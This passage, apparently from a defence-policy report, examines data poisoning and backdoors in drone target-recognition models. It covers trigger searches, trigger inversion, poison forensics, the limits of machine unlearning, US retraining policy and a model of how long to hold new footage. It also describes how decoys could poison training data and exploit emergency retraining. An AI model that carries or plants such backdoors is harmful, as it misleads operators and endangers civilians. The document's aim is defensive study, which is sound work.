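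Testing a retrained model on footage does not reveal a backdoor whose trigger never appears in that footage. Suppose a detector scores 95% on a test set of 10,000 images. If none of the images carries the trigger, the backdoor does not affect the score. If ten do and the detector gets all ten wrong, the score drops by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is less than the variation of about 0.2 points that comes from which images happen to be in the set. A high average score is therefore no reason to think that the model is free of backdoors, even if the test set is made larger with images of the same kind.

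The owner has to look for triggers directly. Staff can list features that occur unusually often with one label in the new batch, such as a roof marking, and add each one to launchers in the test images. If the detector finds 90 of 100 unmarked launchers but only 20 of the same launchers with the marking, the owner should stop the release. Staff should also try an unrelated marking of the same size, in case any roof paint has the same effect. They should repeat any promising test on edited images with real paint on a real vehicle. This search can find only triggers that someone thought to test.

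The last step is to run the new detector alongside the old one on the same video, without sending its output to the pilot or the weapon. If the drone's computer can't run both, headquarters can run the new version on the drone's recorded video. The trial can expose problems with a new camera, and reviewers can use disagreements between the versions to decide which footage to check. But both versions may miss the same launcher, and a two-week trial may include very few launchers.

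### TrojAI and SABER

The largest effort to find backdoors in finished models was TrojAI, which IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began in 2020. Its teams built detectors, and NIST and other laboratories prepared models to test them on. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the programme's findings. TrojAI concentrated on models after training because many organisations buy or download models and never see the training data.

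*Weight analysis* checks a model's weights for statistical anomalies, without running the model on any images. It is fast and worked best on small models when the teams had reference models to compare with. On large, complex models, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to detect. The method is fairly well suited to a small drone detector, because the owner can train its own reference models on the vetted set.

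*Trigger inversion* tries to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger from the model itself. In a typical version, software adjusts a small pattern until adding it to ordinary images of one class makes the model give most of them the wrong label. If one label needs a much smaller pattern than the others, the model may have a backdoor. This helps with the main weakness of a manual trigger search, where someone has to guess the pattern first. Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitive rounds, but it takes far more computing.

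A positive result does not prove an attack. The programme found that models often develop *natural trojans*, which are false shortcuts learned from ordinary training data, such as linking cows with grass. An enemy can exploit such a shortcut without having planted it. The origin hardly matters for the release decision, because a detector that misses launchers when a certain tarpaulin is present is unfit for use either way.

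A negative result is weaker evidence, because methods that worked on one kind of AI often failed on another, and the teams needed considerable work to adapt them. Before trusting a clean result, an owner should plant backdoors in an isolated copy of its own detector and check whether the tool finds them. Reese and colleagues also conclude that removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance remains an unsolved problem. They recommend data checks, monitoring in use, and a dedicated red team, which attacks its own side's systems to test them.

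DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, runs the SABER programme to learn how attacks affect AI systems in military use (DARPA, *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield*, 2025). According to AFCEA, an association for military communications, the programme starts with four months of planning, then has a nine-month stage with four exercises and repeated tests on unmanned ground vehicles. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million contract in February. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year contract that includes field tests. There seem to be no public results yet, so an owner cannot currently learn from SABER which release test works in the field.

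### Which signs justify a response

A detector that finds 90% of launchers will miss one in ten without any attack. If the misses were unrelated, the chance of five in a row would be one in 100,000. But if all five launchers stood under netting, where the detector misses half, the chance would be one in 32. Before raising an alarm, the owner should compare the failures with the detector's usual miss rate in the same conditions.

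These responses for the running example are judgements, not published rules.

| Sign | Immediate response |
|---|---|
| One missed launcher | Save the recording and the detector's output |
| Repeated misses of vehicles that share a feature | Warn crews, then test earlier versions on the recordings |
| A "launcher" in the training set turns out to be plywood | Inspect the other images from that site and retest the launcher class |
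| Evidence that someone altered images or labels after vetting | Stop the next release and list the versions that used them |
| A trigger works on a real vehicle | Withdraw the detector for that class |

An investigator should first save the exact detector file, the original video and the list of training images, because an update may overwrite them. The investigator then runs the same video through earlier versions of the detector. If version 8 finds the launcher and version 9 misses it, the investigator should first check the data added for version 9, although a changed training setting could also explain the difference.

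### Tracing a failure to its data

*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) introduced the problem of tracing one wrong output to the training examples that caused it. Its tool starts with the input the model got wrong. It groups the training examples by their effect on the model's weights, then approximately removes the influence of one group at a time. If the error remains without a group, the tool rules that group out. It keeps splitting and testing the remaining examples until only those responsible for the error are left.

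Across six types of attack on image and malware models, the tool found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples, and at least 98.4% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. At those rates, it would find about 48 of 50 poisoned images and wrongly flag about one clean image. The tool needs the model, the full training set and the exact input that caused the failure, which is a strong reason to keep original video instead of screenshots.

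An older method, the *influence function*, estimates how much each training example contributed to an output. In Shan and colleagues' tests, it scored below 69% on both measures against a simple backdoor, and on a larger dataset it had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors. They point out that poisoned images work as a group, so each one contributes little on its own. *Delta-Influence* (2024), which uses influence functions, also starts from one affected test example, finds the responsible training data and then removes its effect.

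If the owner has kept the 20 models from the vote, the investigator can start with less work by running all 20 on the image of the launcher that the released detector missed. If three models also miss it, the investigator checks the sources they were trained on first. If none does, the poisoned images may be spread across many sources. For example, if ten sources each supplied five of 50 poisoned images, each affected model would have trained on only five, which may be too few to cause the failure that all 50 caused together.

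Allies who refuse to pool their footage can use federated learning, in which each trains on its own data and shares only changes to the model. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for tracing an attack to the participants responsible. It also reports that existing defences during training often had limited effect when participants' data differed greatly, as footage from two armies probably would.

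Shan and colleagues want very few false positives because one could lead to a false accusation. Here, even a correct result can lead to a false accusation, because images of plywood can be traced to a crew and an annotator who may have done their jobs honestly.

### Going back to an earlier version

Suppose version 10 finds 85% of ordinary launchers but none with a certain roof marking. Version 8 predates the suspect data and finds 60% of all launchers, because it has never learned the newest type. If one launcher in five has the marking, version 10 still finds 68% overall, which looks better than version 8. But the enemy could easily reduce that to zero by painting the marking on every launcher.

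Running both versions of the detector and reporting whatever either one finds would locate at least 80% of launchers now, and still 60% if the enemy marked them all, but it would also combine their false alarms. Requiring a pilot to confirm each target is no substitute, because the pilot is never asked to confirm a launcher that the detector missed.

The earlier version may be poisoned too. Slow poisoning could have started before version 8, or the same decoy site may have supplied training images for several versions. Before going back to version 8, the owner should run it on the failed recordings and repeat the trigger test. It also helps to keep a fallback trained only on vetted images and to test it every month against current vehicles and paint. Without those tests, the owner may discover only in an emergency that the fallback can't recognise many of the vehicles the enemy now uses.

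### Rebuilding and the limits of unlearning

To rebuild the detector, the owner removes the suspect sources and trains again from a version that predates them. Continuing from version 10 would keep whatever that version learned from them. Removing only the images identified as poisoned is risky, because any that were missed would be used to train the new model. Excluding all images from two units removes 500 of the month's 5,000, a modest loss if the evidence against those units is good. If the problem is a decoy site, the owner should exclude every image of the site, whichever unit filmed it.

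*Machine unlearning* tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data, without retraining it from scratch. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight methods on image classifiers and language models. The methods were given every poisoned example, which a real investigator would rarely have. Even with a fairly large computing budget, no method removed the effects of every type of attack, and success on one task did not reliably carry over to another.

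One test shows why a normal score after unlearning can mislead. Researchers added faint random noise to some training images and kept a copy of the noise. The noise hardly affected accuracy, but the trained model's responses to small changes in those images correlated with the noise. After perfect unlearning, this correlation would be no stronger than with noise the model had never encountered, so a stronger correlation means that the model still carries traces of the data.

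Other researchers have tried to unlearn poison when they know only part of it. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, improved an existing method, reducing the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41% and removing more of the poison's effect. They warn that ordinary retraining also fails when only part of the poison is known. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) notes that existing methods get worse quickly when the owner has identified less than 80% of the manipulated data. *MUBox* (2025) found that results varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack, even when all the manipulated data had been identified.

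*Hidden Poison* and *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) describe attacks that stay dormant until the owner removes part of the planted data. A model that has been rebuilt or made to unlearn data therefore needs the full set of release tests again.

Unlearning appeals most to owners of huge models that take months to train. A drone detector with 105,000 training images is small enough to retrain from scratch, and Pawelczyk and colleagues currently see limited benefit in unlearning over retraining. For the detector's owner, unlearning is at best a stopgap while the new version trains.

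Other models are probably affected too. The owner can use the saved lists of image hashes to find models trained on the suspect images, and should add any that started from version 9 or 10 or learned from their pseudo-labels. On a shared platform like Avengers Labs, the ministry would have to tell companies which of their models to retest. The owner also needs a list of which drones run which version, because a unit that has been out of contact for three weeks may still be using version 10 after headquarters has withdrawn it.

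## Deciding how fast to retrain

Vetting and testing take time, and in the meantime crews fly with an older detector. If it can't recognise the enemy's newest launcher, the delay can get people killed, just as a poisoned update can. The owner therefore has to decide how long to hold new footage before a released model is trained on it. Defence ministries are pushing hard to shorten that delay.

### From months to days

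The US Navy's Project AMMO retrains the models that help underwater drones find mines. Much of the old delay in updating these models seems to have been unrelated to checking. To update one such drone, the Lionfish, operators pulled out the software and mailed it to engineers, who sent it back six months later. Doug Beck described this process at a trade exhibition in April 2024, according to Taylor (2024). At the time, Beck directed the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces.

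The DIU says commercial software cut the time for an update from six months to a few days. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* puts the reduction at 97%, which leaves five or six days, and reports that the Navy demonstrated it at an exercise in autumn 2023.

Domino's *Mean time to effect* (2026) reports a larger saving, with retraining cut from 12 months to six days and installation of the new model cut from six months to six days. These are a vendor's claims, since Domino supplies software to the project and has a follow-on contract worth up to $99.7 million. The paper's starting point for retraining is twice the DIU's, and it does not explain why. Domino adds that the Navy used to tie software updates to hardware maintenance, so a better model had to wait until the vehicle came back. A force can cut delays from postage and maintenance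 schedules without dropping any checks.

The Aegis Combat System, which US warships use to track and shoot down missiles and drones, is a harder case. *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats* (2026), published by Aegis's maker, Lockheed Martin, describes how ships' mission data go to the company's AI centre, where specialists use them to update the weights that help the radar tell real threats from other tracks. The company claims this step used to take weeks by hand and now takes hours. It is also working with the Navy to move the processing aboard ship, so that Aegis can learn in almost real time.

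### What fits into six days

None of these accounts explains what assurance work the Navy did in the shorter cycle. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Arize Ai — AMMO*, a catalogue entry for one of the project's tools, lists monitoring, rapid retraining and validation as Pentagon needs. Domino mentions access controls, accreditation and audit-ready data. Neither source describes how anyone confirms that a mine-shaped sonar echo came from a mine, although an enemy could sink scrap metal decoys as cheaply as it can put up plywood ones. The Navy is unlikely to publish its vetting methods, so their absence from a sales page proves little. A reviewer with access should ask for a list of the checks in the old and new cycles, with the staff hours spent on each.

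In the running example, such a list might include inspecting 1,500 random images, which takes reviewers about 50 hours, and 110 images of launchers, which takes 18 hours. This work would fit in a six-day cycle, because three people could do both inspections in three working days and, with enough computers, the owner could train and test the model in the other three.

A short retraining cycle leaves no time for a second flight two weeks later to see whether a mobile launcher has moved, or for a two-week trial of the new detector alongside the old one. More staff would not help, because this evidence takes time to appear. For a mine-hunting force, the equivalent of the second flight might be sending a diver to look at a detected object.

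Short cycles also produce small batches. If a normal month brings 20 images of launchers, six days bring four, and no statistical test can find a suspicious group among four images. The owner can avoid this by testing the last two or three months of data together, however often it releases a model.

Lockheed Martin says every Aegis update uses the same certified software, and that the company and the Navy have automated the testing. Automated tests can replay thousands of old engagements in an hour and show whether the radar still handles them correctly. But the weights determine how the system separates threats from other tracks, so certified software can behave differently after an update even if the code is unchanged. Replaying old engagements also can't show whether this week's recordings were labeled correctly.

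Processing data aboard ship would let a single unit, or an enemy near it, influence a larger share of the data. In the running example, a drone unit supplies 5% of a month's images when headquarters collects them from 20 units, but it would supply 100% if its drones retrained only on their own footage. An enemy who flew odd-looking decoy drones past one ship for a week could fill much of that ship's new data. The damage would be limited to that ship unless the fleet shared the new weights. Lockheed Martin does not say whether its specialists would still inspect the data before the ship's model was retrained.

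### What American policy asks of retraining data

The Pentagon has used the name Department of War alongside its legal name since September 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*, 2025). In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth tells his commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't define alignment, but in AI the term usually means that a system does what its makers intend, which a poisoned detector doesn't do.

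Hegseth wants to remove "blockers" in areas that include test and evaluation, certification and security approvals. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth called such barriers operational risks in a speech about the same policy.

The strategy's data provisions are mostly about access. Anyone who refuses a data request from the Chief Digital and AI Office has seven days to justify the refusal to the under secretary for research and engineering. The office has been called the Super Intelligence Office since November but has kept the same programmes, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The public text of the strategy contains no instruction to check where training data came from or whether their labels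 are correct. It orders the office to measure how fast projects deploy, but not how often they have to withdraw a model.

The Navy followed in July with a seven-page strategy of its own. It repeats Hegseth's judgement on speed and alignment, as The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports. Its main measure is *mean time to effect*, the time from capturing new data to acting on them in battle. The strategy puts testing in the last of its five stages, together with use, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy CTO*.

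If a programme is judged only on how quickly it retrains models on new images, each day an image spends in quarantine counts against the staff who put it there, and they get no credit for keeping pictures of plywood decoys out of the training data. The programme could correct for this by also reporting how many training images it later had to relabel or remove, and how long the models trained on them were in service.

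The U.S. Navy also wants to "push risk determinations to the lowest level" (*Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data and Artificial*, 2026). This makes sense when the people at that level know the most about the data, as a drone crew does about its own flights, but less sense if the commander who needs the update becomes the only person who can approve it.

The Navy wants an AI War Council in place by the end of December 2026 to authorise in advance wartime changes to the rules on data sharing and AI deployment, according to DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy to ‘out-learn and out-fight any…’* (2026). The Navy could then drop checks wholesale once a war starts. But the council could also help protect those checks, because in peacetime it can decide calmly which ones a crew may skip, for how long and for which models.

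### What the law and testing rules add

Congress has given poisoning more attention than the Pentagon gives it in its strategy. Section 1512 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires a department-wide AI security policy that covers data poisoning, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Congress also asked for a report on threats and security measures by 31 August 2026, as a summary in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* notes.

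Section 1513 requires a security framework for the AI the Pentagon acquires. *AI supply chain and security*, an analysis by the law firm Freshfields, quotes the risks the framework has to address, which include data poisoning in supply chains and adversarial tampering. These terms fit a supplier's bad dataset or an intruder who edits files, but not a plywood decoy launcher filmed by the force's own drone. A contract officer could meet the written requirements of both sections and still have no procedure for decoys.

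The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive a statute, so it cannot cancel either obligation, but it could probably waive many of the department's rules for meeting them. A requirement that new footage wait two weeks for corroboration, for example, would be a department rule unless Congress wrote it into law. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, describes AI cybersecurity as an area where the Pentagon and Congress appear to agree, so these sections may fare better than other safeguards.

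The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027 is unfinished. On 15 October 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a bill passed by the House with one still at the committee stage in the Senate. The House bill would create a programme for reporting and fixing AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. If that programme accepted reports of mislabelled decoys, a force that found some could warn others that had trained on the same footage. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the bill also included a framework for deploying AI models faster on the Pentagon's shared platforms, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*.

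The most relevant American testing rule is in the 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. It required developers to test a weapon again after changes to how it operates, including changes that result from machine learning. Under that rule, a retrained target recogniser in an autonomous weapon needs new tests even if the rest of the software stays the same. The directive is departmental policy, not a statute.

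Britain's equivalent is JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI. It calls for assurance throughout a system's life and makes senior officers responsible for it. A British officer would struggle to give that assurance for a detector trained on Avengers Labs, because the developers can't look at the footage. The officer would need either evidence from the Ukrainian ministry about the data or a much longer programme of tests in Britain.

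### The case for each side

People who want faster updates have good reason. Alex Campbell, the DIU's lead for the Navy, points out in a case study by the software company Latent AI that the seabed in the Red Sea looks different from the seabed off Hawaii, and that the enemy's tactics keep changing. A mine-hunting model that is six months out of date may lead a ship into a mine. In the earlier rollback example, the old detector found 60% of launchers and the new one 85%. If ten launchers come within view of the drones each week, keeping the old detector leaves an average of 2.5 more of them unstruck.

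Fast updates also remove poison sooner once someone has found it. Suppose a strike team discovers that its target was a wooden decoy, and the owner removes the decoy images from the training data the same day. The corrected detector would arrive three months later on average if the owner updates every six months, but three days later if the owner updates every six days. Until someone finds the poison, an owner who retrains every six days on the same bad images will release the same fault about 60 times a year.

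Shorter cycles also leave less time for contrary evidence to turn up before release, and they give the enemy faster feedback. If the force updates its detector twice a year, an enemy who tries a new decoy waits months to see whether the next version treats real launchers differently, and by then much else has changed. If the force updates every six days, the enemy can try a decoy on Monday and watch for a change the following week.

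This feedback is poor, however, because the enemy sees only which vehicles get hit. If the enemy drives ten launchers past the drones in a week and loses four instead of six, the difference could easily be chance. Unless the enemy has captured a copy of the detector, it would need many weeks of consistent results to learn which decoys work. Faster feedback therefore seems less dangerous than having less time to corroborate the data, at least when the enemy can only change what the drones see.

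### A model of the wait

A simple invented model illustrates the tradeoff between delay and the risk of poisoning. The loss is the number of missed launchers that an up-to-date, unpoisoned detector would have found. The old detector misses c such launchers a week, so waiting h weeks means missing c·h. If the owner released the new detector immediately, poison would cause it to miss R launchers on average. For example, R is 6 if there is a 10% chance of poison that would cause 60 misses.

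While the data wait, staff find and remove some of the poison, and the expected loss falls to R·exp(−h/τ). After τ weeks, 37% of the loss remains, and after 2τ weeks, 14%. The total expected loss is:

L(h) = c·h + R·exp(−h/τ)

The owner should keep waiting as long as another day prevents more loss than it causes. The two are equal when c = (R/τ)·exp(−h/τ), so the best wait is:

h* = τ·ln(R/(cτ))

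If this is negative, the best wait is zero. If R is 6, c is 1 and τ is 2 weeks, the best wait is 2·ln 3, or about 2.2 weeks.

| Wait | Launchers missed while waiting | Expected loss from poison | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 6 days | 0.9 | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| 2.2 weeks | 2.2 | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| 4 weeks | 4.0 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| 26 weeks | 26.0 | 0.0 | 26.0 |

In this example, waiting six days and waiting four weeks work about equally well, and neither is much worse than the best wait. Waiting half a year is far worse, even though hardly any poison remains after it. An owner with these numbers should worry less about the exact number of days than about cutting the wait from months to weeks.

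If the enemy brings in a new type of launcher and the old detector misses three launchers a week instead of one, c is 3. R/(cτ) is then 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the owner should release the new detector at once. The first week of waiting would prevent an expected 2.4 misses from poisoning, but the old detector would miss three launchers in that week.

In this model, Hegseth's judgement that slowness is the greater risk means that cτ is at least as large as R. That holds in the emergency but not in the ordinary month. It can't be right as a rule for every AI model in a department, because R and c differ greatly between a chatbot that summarises reports and a detector that guides a weapon.

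The speed of the checks affects both the best wait and the total loss. If another sensor on the same flight could confirm most launchers, τ might fall from two weeks to half a week. The best wait would then be 1.2 weeks, and the total loss would drop from 4.2 launchers to 1.7. If τ were six weeks, the best wait would be zero, because the checks would find too little poison per week to justify the delay. Slow checks are therefore a poor reason for a long wait, and buying thermal cameras may settle the dispute between the testers and the commanders better than a compromise on dates.

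### What the model leaves out

Waiting reduces the loss only if someone examines the footage in the meantime. Otherwise, the footage is just as poisoned after 2.2 weeks, and less current. Some poison will go undetected however long the wait, such as footage of a decoy that burned before a second drone arrived. If a quarter of the expected loss can never be removed, waiting can affect only 4.5 of the 6 launchers in that loss, and the best wait falls to 1.6 weeks (2·ln 2.25).

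Nobody knows R, because although an owner can estimate how many wrong labels the launcher class tolerates, the chance that an enemy has staged images is mostly guesswork. A wrong estimate of R adds few losses, however. If R is really 12, the best wait is 3.6 weeks, and an owner who waits 2.2 weeks loses 6.2 launchers on average instead of 5.6. A more serious problem is that the model counts only average losses. It treats a 10% chance of losing 60 launchers on the first day of an offensive as equal to a certain loss of six spread over a year, but a commander could survive the gradual loss and might lose the war through the sudden one.

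The model also leaves out the enemy's ability to adapt to the force's retraining policy. A real enemy who learned that the force waits about two weeks would leave its decoys standing for three. Worse, it could exploit the rule that emergencies justify immediate release. It could build a few plywood vehicles of a previously unseen type and let drones film them to prompt a rushed update.

The model covers the delay between filming and release, which is easy to confuse with the time between releases. An owner can hold every image for three weeks and still release a new detector every week, each trained on footage three weeks older than it would otherwise be. This requires storage and a careful record of which images are at which stage, but it allows quick corrections without cutting the time for corroboration. A programme that announces a six-day cycle may be doing this, or it may be training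 on last week's footage, so a reviewer has to ask which.

### Urgent and standard updates

The best wait varies greatly with the situation, so a single deadline would be too slow in an emergency and too fast the rest of the time. The owner can instead use two update routes, one for emergencies and one for all other updates. The limits below are judgements for the running example, and neither the Pentagon nor the British ministry prescribes them.

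| | Urgent route | Standard route |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | Evidence that is expensive to fake, such as a wreck or confirmed losses | The calendar |
| What may change | A small add-on that looks for one new vehicle | The whole detector |
| Uncorroborated images of rare vehicles | At most ten | None |
| Time for checks | Two days | About three weeks |
| Who approves | Data custodian, intelligence analyst and the commander who asked for it | Data custodian and head of testing |
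| How long it stays in use | Eight weeks, then it expires | Until the next standard release |

The urgent route reduces R through its narrow scope and its limit on images. If these lower the expected loss from 6 to 1.5, R is below cτ even in an ordinary month, and there is no reason to wait longer than the two days the basic checks take.

Most of this reduction comes from leaving the standard detector unchanged. The add-on is a separate small model that runs on the same video, and the drone reports whatever either of them finds. If the standard detector finds 60 of 100 launchers, it still finds those 60 however badly someone has poisoned the add-on. A poisoned add-on can only miss the new vehicle or raise false alarms. But false alarms make work for crews, who would have to dismiss ten a day if the add-on mistook 2% of ordinary trucks for the new launcher and the drones filmed 500 trucks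 a day. The drone's computer also needs enough spare capacity to run both models.

Images can wait up to a month for their batch to close and another three weeks for the standard checks. Eight weeks is therefore enough time for the images behind the add-on either to enter a full release or to fail the checks. Without an expiry date, a stopgap that works reasonably well tends to stay in service for years, after people have forgotten that it rests on ten unconfirmed images. The owner should also keep the add-on's outputs out of the pseudo-labels, because otherwise its guesses will continue to influence retraining after it expires.

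Unlike a withdrawal order from headquarters, an expiry date inside the add-on's file works even on a drone that has been out of contact for weeks. But a jammed or spoofed satellite clock could switch the add-on off early, so the software should warn the crew before take-off and never remove the add-on in flight. If the new launcher is still killing people after eight weeks and nobody has confirmed any images, the same three people can renew the add-on, but they should have to explain in writing why the evidence is still missing.

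The condition for starting an emergency retrain is the main protection against an enemy who stages an emergency. Even alarming video should not be enough without evidence that is much harder to fake, such as wreckage, a captured manual or missiles that landed where no known launcher could have fired them. This requirement may sometimes delay retraining by a few days when a new weapon is real but has been seen only on video. In the meantime, the force can send crews a warning and a picture of the weapon without retraining the model.

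The owner should also watch how often units use the urgent route. If one update in 20 is urgent, the process is probably working. If half are, either the enemy is changing its equipment very quickly or commanders are using the route to avoid the standard checks.

### When the model informs the use of force

Light checks are enough for a detector that only sorts footage for annotators, because the annotators can correct its mistakes if they also review a random sample of the footage it leaves out.

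When a detector points out targets to a pilot, the pilot can catch its false alarms but not its misses, so the detector needs strict tests for misses in each target class and season. Some drones with an Avengers model search for targets on their own, so nobody catches their false alarms either. If a poisoned model misclassifies a truck full of civilians as a launcher, the truck may be hit before any human has seen the image.

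It would be wrong for the waiting-time model to treat that truck as equivalent to some number of missed launchers. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which binds Britain and Ukraine, obliges attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. This duty still applies when an update is urgent. What is feasible may depend on the time available, but it is hard to argue that checking a second sensor on the same drone is infeasible.

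For weapons that strike without a pilot's confirmation, the owner should therefore accept only standard releases. An urgent add-on can still run on these drones, as long as its detections go to a person and cannot start an attack. The standard checks should also be stricter than for other models. If a poisoned update could do 20 launchers' worth of harm even before counting civilians, the formula gives a wait of 4.6 weeks with c at 1 and τ at 2. The owner could use that time for a longer trial alongside the old version and for tests with real vehicles, including the civilian trucks and buses that drive in the area.

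Such a drone may encounter the new launcher in the weeks before the next standard release and fly past it. A force that finds this unacceptable can have a pilot make the final decision until the release is ready. This requires crews and radio links, and jamming may make pilot control impossible in some sectors. There, the commander has to choose between drones with an older detector and no autonomous drones, and should know which vehicles the older detector was not trained to recognize.
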